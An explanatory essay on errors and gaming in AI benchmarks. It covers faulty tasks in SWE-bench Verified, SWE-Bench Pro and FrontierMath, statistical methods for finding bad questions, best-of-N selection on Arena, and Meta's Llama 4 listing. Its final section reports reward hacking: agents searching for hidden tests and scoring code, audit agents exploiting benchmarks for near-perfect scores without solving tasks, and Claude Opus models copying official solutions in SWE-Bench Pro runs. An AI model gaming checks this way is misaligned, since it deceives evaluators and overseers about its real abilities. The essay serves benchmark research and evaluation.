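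A model could exceed this ceiling. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model can sometimes guess the name of a function. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points. But a score well above 84% would be a reason to check for leaked answers and lucky guesses before concluding that the model is better at programming. The highest score listed on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page in November 2026 was 83%.

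These faults remained for 18 months. OpenAI, which had put the set together, found and announced the mistakes itself, which is more than many publishers do. But OpenAI also competed on the benchmark, and Epoch AI listed Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of GPT-5.2 by 77% to 74%, so OpenAI had some reason to prefer another test. The case against SWE-bench Verified doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI's motives, because anyone can compare the tasks in OpenAI's examples with the public code.

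### SWE-Bench Pro and the retraction

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses longer and more realistic tasks. It had checked SWE-Bench Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It had not yet published a comparable audit of SWE-Bench Pro's tests.

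The next day a programmer posted an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks, done with Claude's help, and pleaded with developers not to switch. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task is to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supply an email address, so they never check the new feature. The audit also found tests that required incorrect behaviour. In one project the operator "is not one of" had mistakenly worked like "is one of", and the tests still required the mistaken result, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

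OpenAI continued to use SWE-Bench Pro. In April 2026, it reported scores of 58.6% for GPT‑5.5 and 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 in *Introducing GPT‑5.5*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company withdrew its advice in July after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. For each of these, AI agents then ran tests and read nearby files in the project's code to see whether a competent programmer could have worked out a missing detail. A researcher made the final judgement and confirmed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

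Some tasks classed as "broken" can still be solved. The category covers overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions, but also low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The agents' review put low-coverage tests at 4.1% of the benchmark. A model that passed all of those tasks and every sound one would score 76.7%, yet the best score had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Models must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests or instructions the auditors considered unfair. They may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the original fix, or the auditors may have classed some tasks as broken that were only hard.

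The outside audit and OpenAI's differ on how common lenient tests are. In 9.4% of tasks, OpenAI's engineers most often chose low coverage as the problem, a much smaller share than the February audit suggested. OpenAI's evidence is better on overly strict tests, because five engineers looked at every flagged task, while the outside auditor relied heavily on one AI model. It is weaker on lenient tests, because the filter that flagged tasks drew partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrongly accepted solution doesn't leave one. The engineers also didn't review the other 445 tasks, so the true share of faulty tasks may be higher than 30%.

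OpenAI's advice stood for about five months, although a public warning against it appeared within a day. The retraction confirms much of that warning but doesn't mention it. Another programmer checked the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers, but got no reply. None of these people could make the publisher, or OpenAI as the benchmark's most prominent supporter, answer them.

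OpenAI acknowledged that it uses evaluation results in deployment decisions and that faulty evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough. Its retraction addresses future use of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not say whether it had revisited any earlier decision. Those decisions may not have needed to change, since its April assessment of GPT-5.5 drew on many other tests, including ones specific to biology and cybersecurity, but only OpenAI has the records to establish this.

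### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are much harder to check than ordinary coding tasks. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, November 2024) introduced the benchmark as hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. Solving one typically takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Early human reviews suggested that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied.

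Epoch AI, which publishes FrontierMath, made some small repairs to it in January 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two faulty problems in the hardest tier, where each problem was worth about two points. The grading program for one was wrong, so Epoch regraded stored answers, and several OpenAI models gained credit. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch corrected it and retested every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Epoch also found an error in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the answer key was for the question the author had meant to ask.

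On 11 May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were correct. Human reviewers checked the flags, and Epoch released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42%. This matches the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, which lists 135 of the 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, a total of 147. Errors affected 128 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4.

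Scores rose sharply, although the models had not changed. The old figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, and the one for GPT-5.2 from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The new figures come from Epoch AI for GPT-5.2, The Decoder for GPT-5.5 and, for GPT-5.5 Pro, a secondary leaderboard that Digital Applied quotes. The last column is an estimate of what the old score would have been if the errors were the only difference. It is the new score multiplied by the share of problems that had been sound, which was 57.3% in Tiers 1–3 and 62% in Tier 4.

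| Model and tier | Version 1 | Version 2 | Expected version 1 score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | about 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2, Tier 4 | 17% | 32% | 20% |

In Tiers 1–3, the errors account for the whole increase. In Tier 4, the scores of the two GPT-5.5 models rose by more than the errors can explain. Chance could explain some of this, because the tier has fewer than 50 problems and the new scores have margins of error of about seven points. Different test settings may also have contributed, or the errors may have been concentrated in problems these models could solve.

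Errors in the old version limited the score a model could get, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. A model that made no mistakes would have scored about 57% on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% in April 2026, and a reader of the launch table would have concluded that it couldn't solve nearly half the problems, but it fails only about one in eight on the corrected version.

Epoch AI reports that the ranking of models stayed similar. One would expect this, because when an answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem loses credit, and the stronger models score lower but stay ahead. The gaps between models did change, with GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2 on Tier 4 growing from 18 points before the correction to about 43 afterwards. Weak models gained almost nothing, since they could not have solved the affected problems anyway. Claude Opus 4.5, which The Decoder reported as below 10%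 on Tier 4 in early 2026, scores only 5% on version 2. Before the correction, FrontierMath was probably good enough for picking the best model, but it gave a badly distorted picture of how good the models were at mathematics and how quickly they were improving.

FrontierMath is private, which protects it from the kind of leak that affected SWE-bench, but OpenAI funded it and has access to most of the problems. OpenAI has every problem in Tiers 1–3 but lacks some of the solutions, and Epoch AI withholds some Tier 4 problems entirely. If OpenAI's models had learned from this material, they should do better on the part OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions it lacks. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the withheld ones.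 Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the held-out groups are small and the comparison predates the corrections, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

Some of the errors had gone uncorrected for 19 months. As with SWE-bench Verified, the publisher found and announced them itself. Epoch also warned readers a month before it had corrected scores, and it keeps the old version online, clearly labeled. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5, published 18 days before that warning, still lists scores of 51.7% and 35.4% for the model, with no note that Epoch has since replaced the test. A publisher has no control over copies of its scores that appear elsewhere. Epoch also doesn't say in its notices whether anyone who had relied on the old scores reconsidered a decision.

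### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

Expert review is slow, and the experts who approved SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath missed many errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, Stanford University, 2025) describes a first step that requires less work, which is to look for suspicious questions using results that models have already produced.

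They start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If the average captures all the test's information about a model's ability, the results must follow a formula called the Rasch model. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ − z)), where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. Arena uses the same curve for votes, with a rival model in place of the question.

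Under this formula, a model with higher ability θ is more likely to get any given question right. Results on any two questions should therefore never be negatively correlated, but a wrong answer key can make them so. For example, ten models might answer a multiple-choice question that has the wrong option marked as correct. The five best models all choose the truly correct option and are marked wrong. The five weakest guess, and two of them happen to pick the marked option. Success on this question is now correlated with poor results on other questions, which is a reason for a person to check it.

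Truong and colleagues measure this in three ways. The first is a question's average correlation with each of the others, adjusted because every result is either a pass or a fail. The second compares the question's links to the rest of the test with what chance would produce. The third correlates success on the question with the total score. They tested these measures on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using results from 90 models and a list of 88 faulty questions that earlier reviewers had compiled. All three measures found these questions faster than two simpler methods did, but none found all of them.

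The researchers then ranked the questions in each of nine benchmarks by how suspect they looked and gave the top 50 from each to human reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical tests. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had real flaws. The reviewers also found 16 faulty GSM8K questions that the earlier list had missed. The paper examined only nine benchmarks, and its figure of about 5% is for faulty questions within GSM8K. The university's own summary, Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), makes the more dramatic claim that as many as one benchmark in twenty is invalid.

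Many of the errors were in the grading. One GSM8K question asks for a total in dollars, and the answer is 7. The grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although prices in the question have two decimals. An AI model reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions and people checked its work. About 30 were invalid, nearly all because of grading. In a Thai exam, software that converted scanned pages to text had misread the numeral seven as three, so the correct answer was no longer among the options.

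One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses slang to request a character who is a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, to test whether the model will write a harmful stereotype. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds got better safety scores. This is a false acceptance, because the test counted misunderstanding the request as good judgement.

Faults like these can change rankings because their effect depends on a model's habits rather than its ability. A model that always writes two decimals repeatedly loses credit that an equally good model writing whole numbers keeps. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last among the models tested on the original GSM8K and second on a version that earlier researchers had revised. The top models' scores on such an easy test are so close that a few questions can move a model many places. FrontierMath had a much higher error rate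 but a more stable ranking, so the share of faulty questions is by itself a poor guide to whether the order of models is right.

The method has limits, which the Stanford team mostly acknowledges. A sound question can correlate negatively with the others if it requires a different skill. The statistics also need many varied models, and the team recommends 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. The method cannot detect a wrong answer key if every model fails the question, because there is no pattern of successes and failures to analyse.

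### When every model disagrees with the key

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study from 1 December 2026 in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the answer key had a different one. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found fault with the key on 34 of these questions. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more errors and could not settle the remaining six.

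The answer key was wrong in all 63 cases that anyone could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. One question asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The key's answer is that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook answer, because GDP counts only domestic production.

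Unanimous disagreement is thus a very good sign of a wrong key, but it misses most wrong keys. Of 85 errors that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, all 12 models disagreed with the key on only 34. One likely reason is contamination, because MMLU has been public since 2020 and a model that has memorised a wrong key will reproduce it. Some of the questions may also be so difficult that the models disagree among themselves.

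Together, the known errors and the 29 new ones affect 114 questions, about 2% of those tested. That is trivial for a model scoring 60% but could determine which of two models scoring around 90% ranks higher.

Medical benchmarks show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less certain. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 questions that all 12 models tested got wrong, and on 94 of them at least eight models chose the same wrong answer according to the key. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. It found the same kinds of fault in 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 doubtful questions did not change the order of the models. Only the 60 could have changed it, because questions that every model misses lower all scores equally. The judgements themselves may be wrong, since Claude Opus 5.5 is also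 an AI model and may share the mistakes of the models tested.

This is a serious concern because models do agree on wrong answers. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers matched on more than half of the medical questions in three benchmarks, and between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder benchmark, 79% were. When shown contrary evidence, most wrong majorities kept their answer. They changed it in 14% to 27% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for correct majorities. If the study counted an answer as wrong whenever it differed from the recorded key, though, some of those answers may have been right and the keys wrong. A publisher can use agreement among models to choose which questions to check first, but a qualified person still has to decide which answer is right.

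MMLU's wrong answer keys went uncorrected for up to six years, and outside researchers found and announced them. Correcting them now will change few decisions because developers have already stopped advertising MMLU scores. The Stanford researchers approached benchmark publishers while their tests were still in use. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the study's authors, told Stanford HAI that most publishers agreed measurements should be more reliable but were often reluctant to commit to maintaining their benchmarks after release.

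## How developers raise a score by choosing what to submit

A developer can raise its own score, even on a test with no errors, by trying several versions of a model and publishing only the one that scored highest. This is usually called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of versions. It can work on any benchmark that allows private attempts, but the best evidence comes from Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, because outside researchers found a way to count the private attempts there.

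### From votes to a score

Arena ranks AI models using the Bradley-Terry model, because ranking them by how often they win would make a model that mostly met weak opponents look strong. Under Bradley-Terry, a model's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its strength minus its opponent's.

A program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both pairings, so A's strength exceeds B's, and B's exceeds C's, by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Even if A never meets C, the formula predicts that A would beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time.

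Arena multiplies the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adds a constant so that the scores look like chess ratings. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, and a 100-point lead means 64%.

The prediction for A against C depends on voters asking similar questions in all the pairings. The method also requires each score to come from a fair sample of a model's results. Best-of-N selection violates that requirement because developers publish the highest of several results.

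### Private tests

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The team began looking into the site after noticing that it seemed to show Cohere's model to voters less often than rival models. The connection to Cohere gave them a stake in the result, which they disclose, but also data that only a participant could get.

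Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes. To find them, the researchers had a program visit the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and ask the unnamed models who had trained them. They identified 64 private versions from ten developers. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard before it released the Llama 4 model family that April, and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard.

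These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a launch, so a different company might have stood out in another period. But private testing clearly took place on a large scale. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models, and *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that LMArena confirmed it had helped Meta test Llama 4.

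The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

### What luck is worth

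The gap between the identical copies was due to chance. A vote between evenly matched models is like a coin toss, so after n votes the standard error of a model's strength (the typical size of its chance error) is about 2/√n. In Arena points, this is 173.7 × 2/√n, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes.

Arena's published margins fit this formula well. A 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors. In the October 2026 table in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon has 4,892 votes and a margin of 9 points, compared with 9.7 from the formula.

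Now suppose a developer tests N versions that are equally good. The highest score will on average be above the true one by 0.56 standard errors for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. In points, the expected gain is:

| Equal versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, produced a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes (LMArena, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*). That is close to the 14 points in the table. Ties may explain the difference, because they make scores less noisy than coin tosses would.

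A gain of this size hardly changes how often a model wins, but it can change the model's rank a lot. In the October 2026 table, only 13 points separated second place from ninth. First place can also depend on very few votes. Researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top model by removing two of 57,477 votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

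Luck of this kind fades as new votes arrive. If a version's score is 14 points too high by luck after 3,000 votes, and Arena adds m new votes to the old ones, the expected excess is 14 × 3,000/(3,000 + m). About 8 points remain after 2,000 new votes and 1 point after 40,000. If Arena counts only the new votes, the advantage disappears at once. But developers advertise their scores at launch, when the excess is largest.

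### Versions that voters really prefer

In practice, the versions a developer tests are rarely equal. One may write longer answers and another may be better at code. The winner then scores highest partly by luck and partly because Arena's voters like it more.

Let s be the standard deviation of the versions' true scores, σ the standard error of each measurement, and k the number of standard errors by which the best of N equally good versions is expected to beat their average, which is about 2.25 for 50 versions. The best measured score will exceed the average by about k√(s² + σ²). A share s²/(s² + σ²) of that gain is real, and the rest is luck. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each version gets 3,000 votes, the best of 50 gains about 47 points. About 43 of these are real, and new votes will remove the four that are due to luck.

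The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B are probably an example. Their scores differed by 38 points, whereas their margins of error imply that chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17. Voters therefore probably preferred the higher-scoring version, though perhaps by less than 38 points.

Arena defended this practice in a written response to the paper, quoted by The Decoder, arguing that if testing helps developers optimise models for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a good answer if the developer releases the version it tested, because users then get a model that voters like better. But the resulting ranking still doesn't compare developers fairly. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a family of models that was weaker on average than its rival ranked higher because its developer could choose the best of several versions, while the rival submitted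 only one. The gain is also specific to Arena's visitors, whose preferences may differ from those of, for example, a hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' records.

### Votes as training data

Private tests also give developers data. A developer that runs its own model receives every question Arena's visitors send to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or request a 20% sample.

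Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of the comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small company, ever took part in more than 3.3%.

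This data is useful partly because some questions recur. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, differing only in whether Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively.

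The same training didn't help on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, where the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The copies had improved on Arena's kind of question but not in general knowledge. A large developer with plenty of Arena data can therefore gain an advantage on Arena that its customers may never notice and that a university laboratory cannot easily match. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

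Smaller developers also had less control over how long their models stayed in the competition. Arena had practically stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although its code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 89% of open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. The difference is modest, but retirement can distort a score when visitors' questions change. A model good at Russian gains little if Arena retires it before many Russian speakers arrive. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a change in the questions altered the final ranking.

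### Arena's reply

LMArena answered the paper point by point, and it was right about the most dramatic number, the claim that private testing could add 100 points. That number came from a simulation, not from Arena's votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanied the reply, explains that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and a wider curve produces a larger gain. The simulation also combined luck with real differences between versions. According to the note, those real differences are no problem because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

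The paper's revised version gives two incompatible results for a simulation that uses the Bradley-Terry model. In a summary, ten versions produce a gain of about 100 points, while in the main text 20 versions produce a gain of about 50. The first result would require the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Neither simulated gain is evidence of what happened on Arena. By the time of the revision, The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* had already reported the 100-point figure as a gain from versions with minimal differences.

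Arena also complained that the researchers had left out the margins of error for the two identical copies. The revised paper gives them as about 20 points either way, so they overlap. Identical models would differ by 17 points or more in roughly a quarter of such experiments, so the result isn't evidence that the voting was faulty. But it doesn't refute the criticism of private testing either, because margins this wide let a developer benefit from luck.

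Arena pointed out that the 112% gain comes from ArenaHard, where an AI model, rather than human voters, judges the answers. That is a fair objection to reading the figure as a gain on Arena. But the researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, so the experiment is still reasonable evidence that the data helps. It doesn't establish how many points the data would add on Arena.

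Another dispute, over open models' share of Arena's votes, is mostly settled. Arena said the share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% in the paper, which had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The revised paper's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%. The remaining disagreement is about whether it is fair that two companies received about as much data as 124 open models combined.

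Arena denied giving large developers special treatment. It said that anyone could test as many versions as it had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also denied that its policy was unstated, since it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply, Arena promised that future rules would explicitly allow several versions per developer. A small developer reading the old rules might well not have realised that it could do what Meta did. Arena also acknowledged that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. This is sensible for a chat service, but it gives the most data to developers that are already ahead.

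The case against private testing is therefore weaker, but it still holds. Luck gives a developer a modest, temporary advantage at launch, while choosing among versions that really differ and training on Arena's data can give it a lasting one. The paper doesn't show how large that lasting advantage is for any commercial model.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, announced that "an experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena (quoted in Willison, 2025). This score put Maverick in second place, but the version that developers could download was a different one.

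A Meta spokesperson described the version on Arena as "a chat optimized version we experimented with", according to All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*. In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, this version answered a request for the time with a list of options, with bold text and emojis. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial interest in portraying amateur voters as unreliable, and some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, so this is weak evidence that the voters were wrong.

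Arena can better estimate the effect of style by adding a term γx to the difference in strength in the Bradley-Terry formula, where x measures how much the two answers differ in length or formatting and the program estimates γ from the votes. If voters favour long answers, the extra term accounts for some of the advantage that would otherwise be counted as the model's strength. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for voters favouring the answer on the left, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

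The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that Maverick fell from second place to fifth after the correction for style, so style explains only part of its rank. Developers who compete for uncorrected votes have a reason to make their models write long answers with many bullet points, which users then have to read.

Arena then tested the public version of Maverick, which ranked below rivals that were already months old, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Luck is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because choosing the best of 27 equally good versions would have gained Meta only about 13 points at 3,000 votes, and Meta had openly tuned the experimental version for chat. There is no public record of how many of the 27 private versions were candidates for that place on the leaderboard, or of how they scored.

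In a statement Willison also quotes, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Meta had used the word "experimental" at launch, so it hadn't completely concealed the difference. But a buyer looking at the leaderboard would reasonably have assumed that the model in second place was available.

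Al-Dahle denied that Meta had manipulated its benchmark results. He blamed differences between cloud services for others' failure to reproduce them, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports.

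A developer can apply best-of-N selection separately to each test, reporting the score of whichever version did best. Suppose one version scores 80% on mathematics and 60% on coding, and another scores 60% and 80%. If the developer announces the higher score on each test, the model appears to score 80% on both, though neither version did. Readers can't detect this if the announcement uses one name for both versions.

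LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta's direction, so he had some motive to speak harshly. But his account fits what Meta had already admitted about Arena, and few people were in a better position to know. His account does not show that Meta trained Llama 4 on test answers, which would be a different kind of gaming.

### Consequences for Meta and Arena

The most serious consequences for Meta seem to have been internal. According to LeCun, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Meta later bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for roughly $14–15 billion and put Scale's founder in charge of a new AI laboratory, Particle.news reports. Llama 4 had also disappointed many users, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the benchmarks.

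Arena's response was mild. It released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons for public review, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised clearer rules. Meta could still compete, and in October 2026 its Muse Spark 1.3 ranked ninth on the main leaderboard. Arena could correct a listing, but it couldn't make Meta pay compensation, so anyone who had relied on the old listing would have needed to bring a legal claim.

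Arena has since announced annualised revenue of $100 million, some of it from the developers it ranks. It has also changed its rules, but it rejected the changes that would have limited best-of-N selection most directly. The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with Arena's rules in October 2026, as set out in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
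|---|---|
| Publish all private scores permanently | Developers get the results privately and can withdraw a version during the test |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed number, only the limits of Arena's system |
| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
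| List all retired models | A public list |

According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the list of retired models dates from June 2025, and Arena began releasing all the votes behind the public leaderboard that July. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the public scores, but they still can't tell how many attempts a developer made to get a score.

Arena's main safeguard against scores inflated by luck is a warning label. In its reply to the paper, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The "preliminary" label it introduced in September 2025 is broader, covering any model that Arena first tested anonymously. But the rules now require only "enough" fresh votes, and they don't say whether the earlier votes still count. They also allow a rating to stabilise after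 as few as 1,000 votes. At that number, the best of 50 equally good versions would gain about 25 points by luck, compared with the 11 points Arena calculated for 3,000 votes.

Arena responded more firmly to scores for a model that nobody could obtain. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require a developer that wants a score listed before the public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and to release the model within two weeks. If the models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. If these rules had applied to Llama 4, Meta could not have truthfully confirmed that the experimental Maverick was identical to the released model.

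Testing many versions is also getting faster. Arena's *AutoEval scores* describes a program, trained on millions of past votes, that predicts which answer people would prefer and can rank a new model in under an hour. It picks the better of two models more than 90% of the time when the true gap between them exceeds ten points. Arena suggests using it to shortlist models from a large pool before a full test with human voters. A developer could therefore compare hundreds of versions without waiting for votes. Human votes would later correct the program's mistakes about the winner, but the developer would still have submitted the one version, out of hundreds, best suited to Arena's voters.

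## Agents that pass a test without doing the task

Publishing only the best of many versions is a deliberate choice, but an AI agent can inflate a score without anyone at the developer intending it. An agent is a model that works on a task in steps, running programs and reading files until it submits a result. In the median task, an agent that finds the tests and copies out the five expected answers passes without showing that it can calculate a median.

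Researchers call passing a test without doing the task reward hacking. It is possible because scoring software usually checks only the result, and an agent may have several ways to produce the right one. Reinforcement learning can make it more common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which attempts to find hidden files or scoring code became more frequent, and the training then reinforced them.

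*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) calls a pass unearned when the agent gets it without doing the task. If a model passes 80% of the tasks and a quarter of those passes are unearned, its score without them is 60%. Its real ability probably lies between 60% and 80%, since it might have solved some of the tasks without the shortcut it took.

### The Berkeley audits

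In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that it had attacked eight prominent agent benchmarks with a program built to exploit them. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the program solved no tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (a test of using a desktop computer).

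A month later, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described an automated version of the audit, in which an AI coding agent examined ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line. The agent found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, again without solving a task. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A single weakness in the shared scoring software could therefore leave the whole benchmark open to gaming, and an audit that checks one task at a time could easily miss it.

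The team then had another AI agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when the attacking agent tried again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had sounder designs to begin with, and three rounds of repair brought their share below 10%. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, new exploits kept working. Wang and colleagues conclude that publishers cannot patch such weaknesses one by one and have to separate the agent from the scoring software when they design the test. Wang told Buntz that many agent benchmarks skip the design stage, which was an explicit part of traditional software development.

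The near-perfect scores show what an attacker can achieve by studying a benchmark's code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models given only the task descriptions could exploit 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) in five benchmarks. Neither study measures how often a model takes a shortcut when simply asked to solve the task, which would require records of ordinary runs.

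### What models did on SWE-Bench Pro

The computers on which agents took SWE-Bench Pro held the full history of each software project, including the official solution, according to Datacurve. Most models did not use the solution, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed, ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports.

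Copying could have changed which model looked best. In OpenAI's April launch table, Opus 4.7 was 5.7 points ahead of GPT-5.5. If Opus copied the solution in 12% of its runs and would otherwise have failed about half of those tasks, and GPT-5.5 never copied, that lead disappears. Anthropic may have removed the solutions in its own tests, but a reader couldn't tell from the score.

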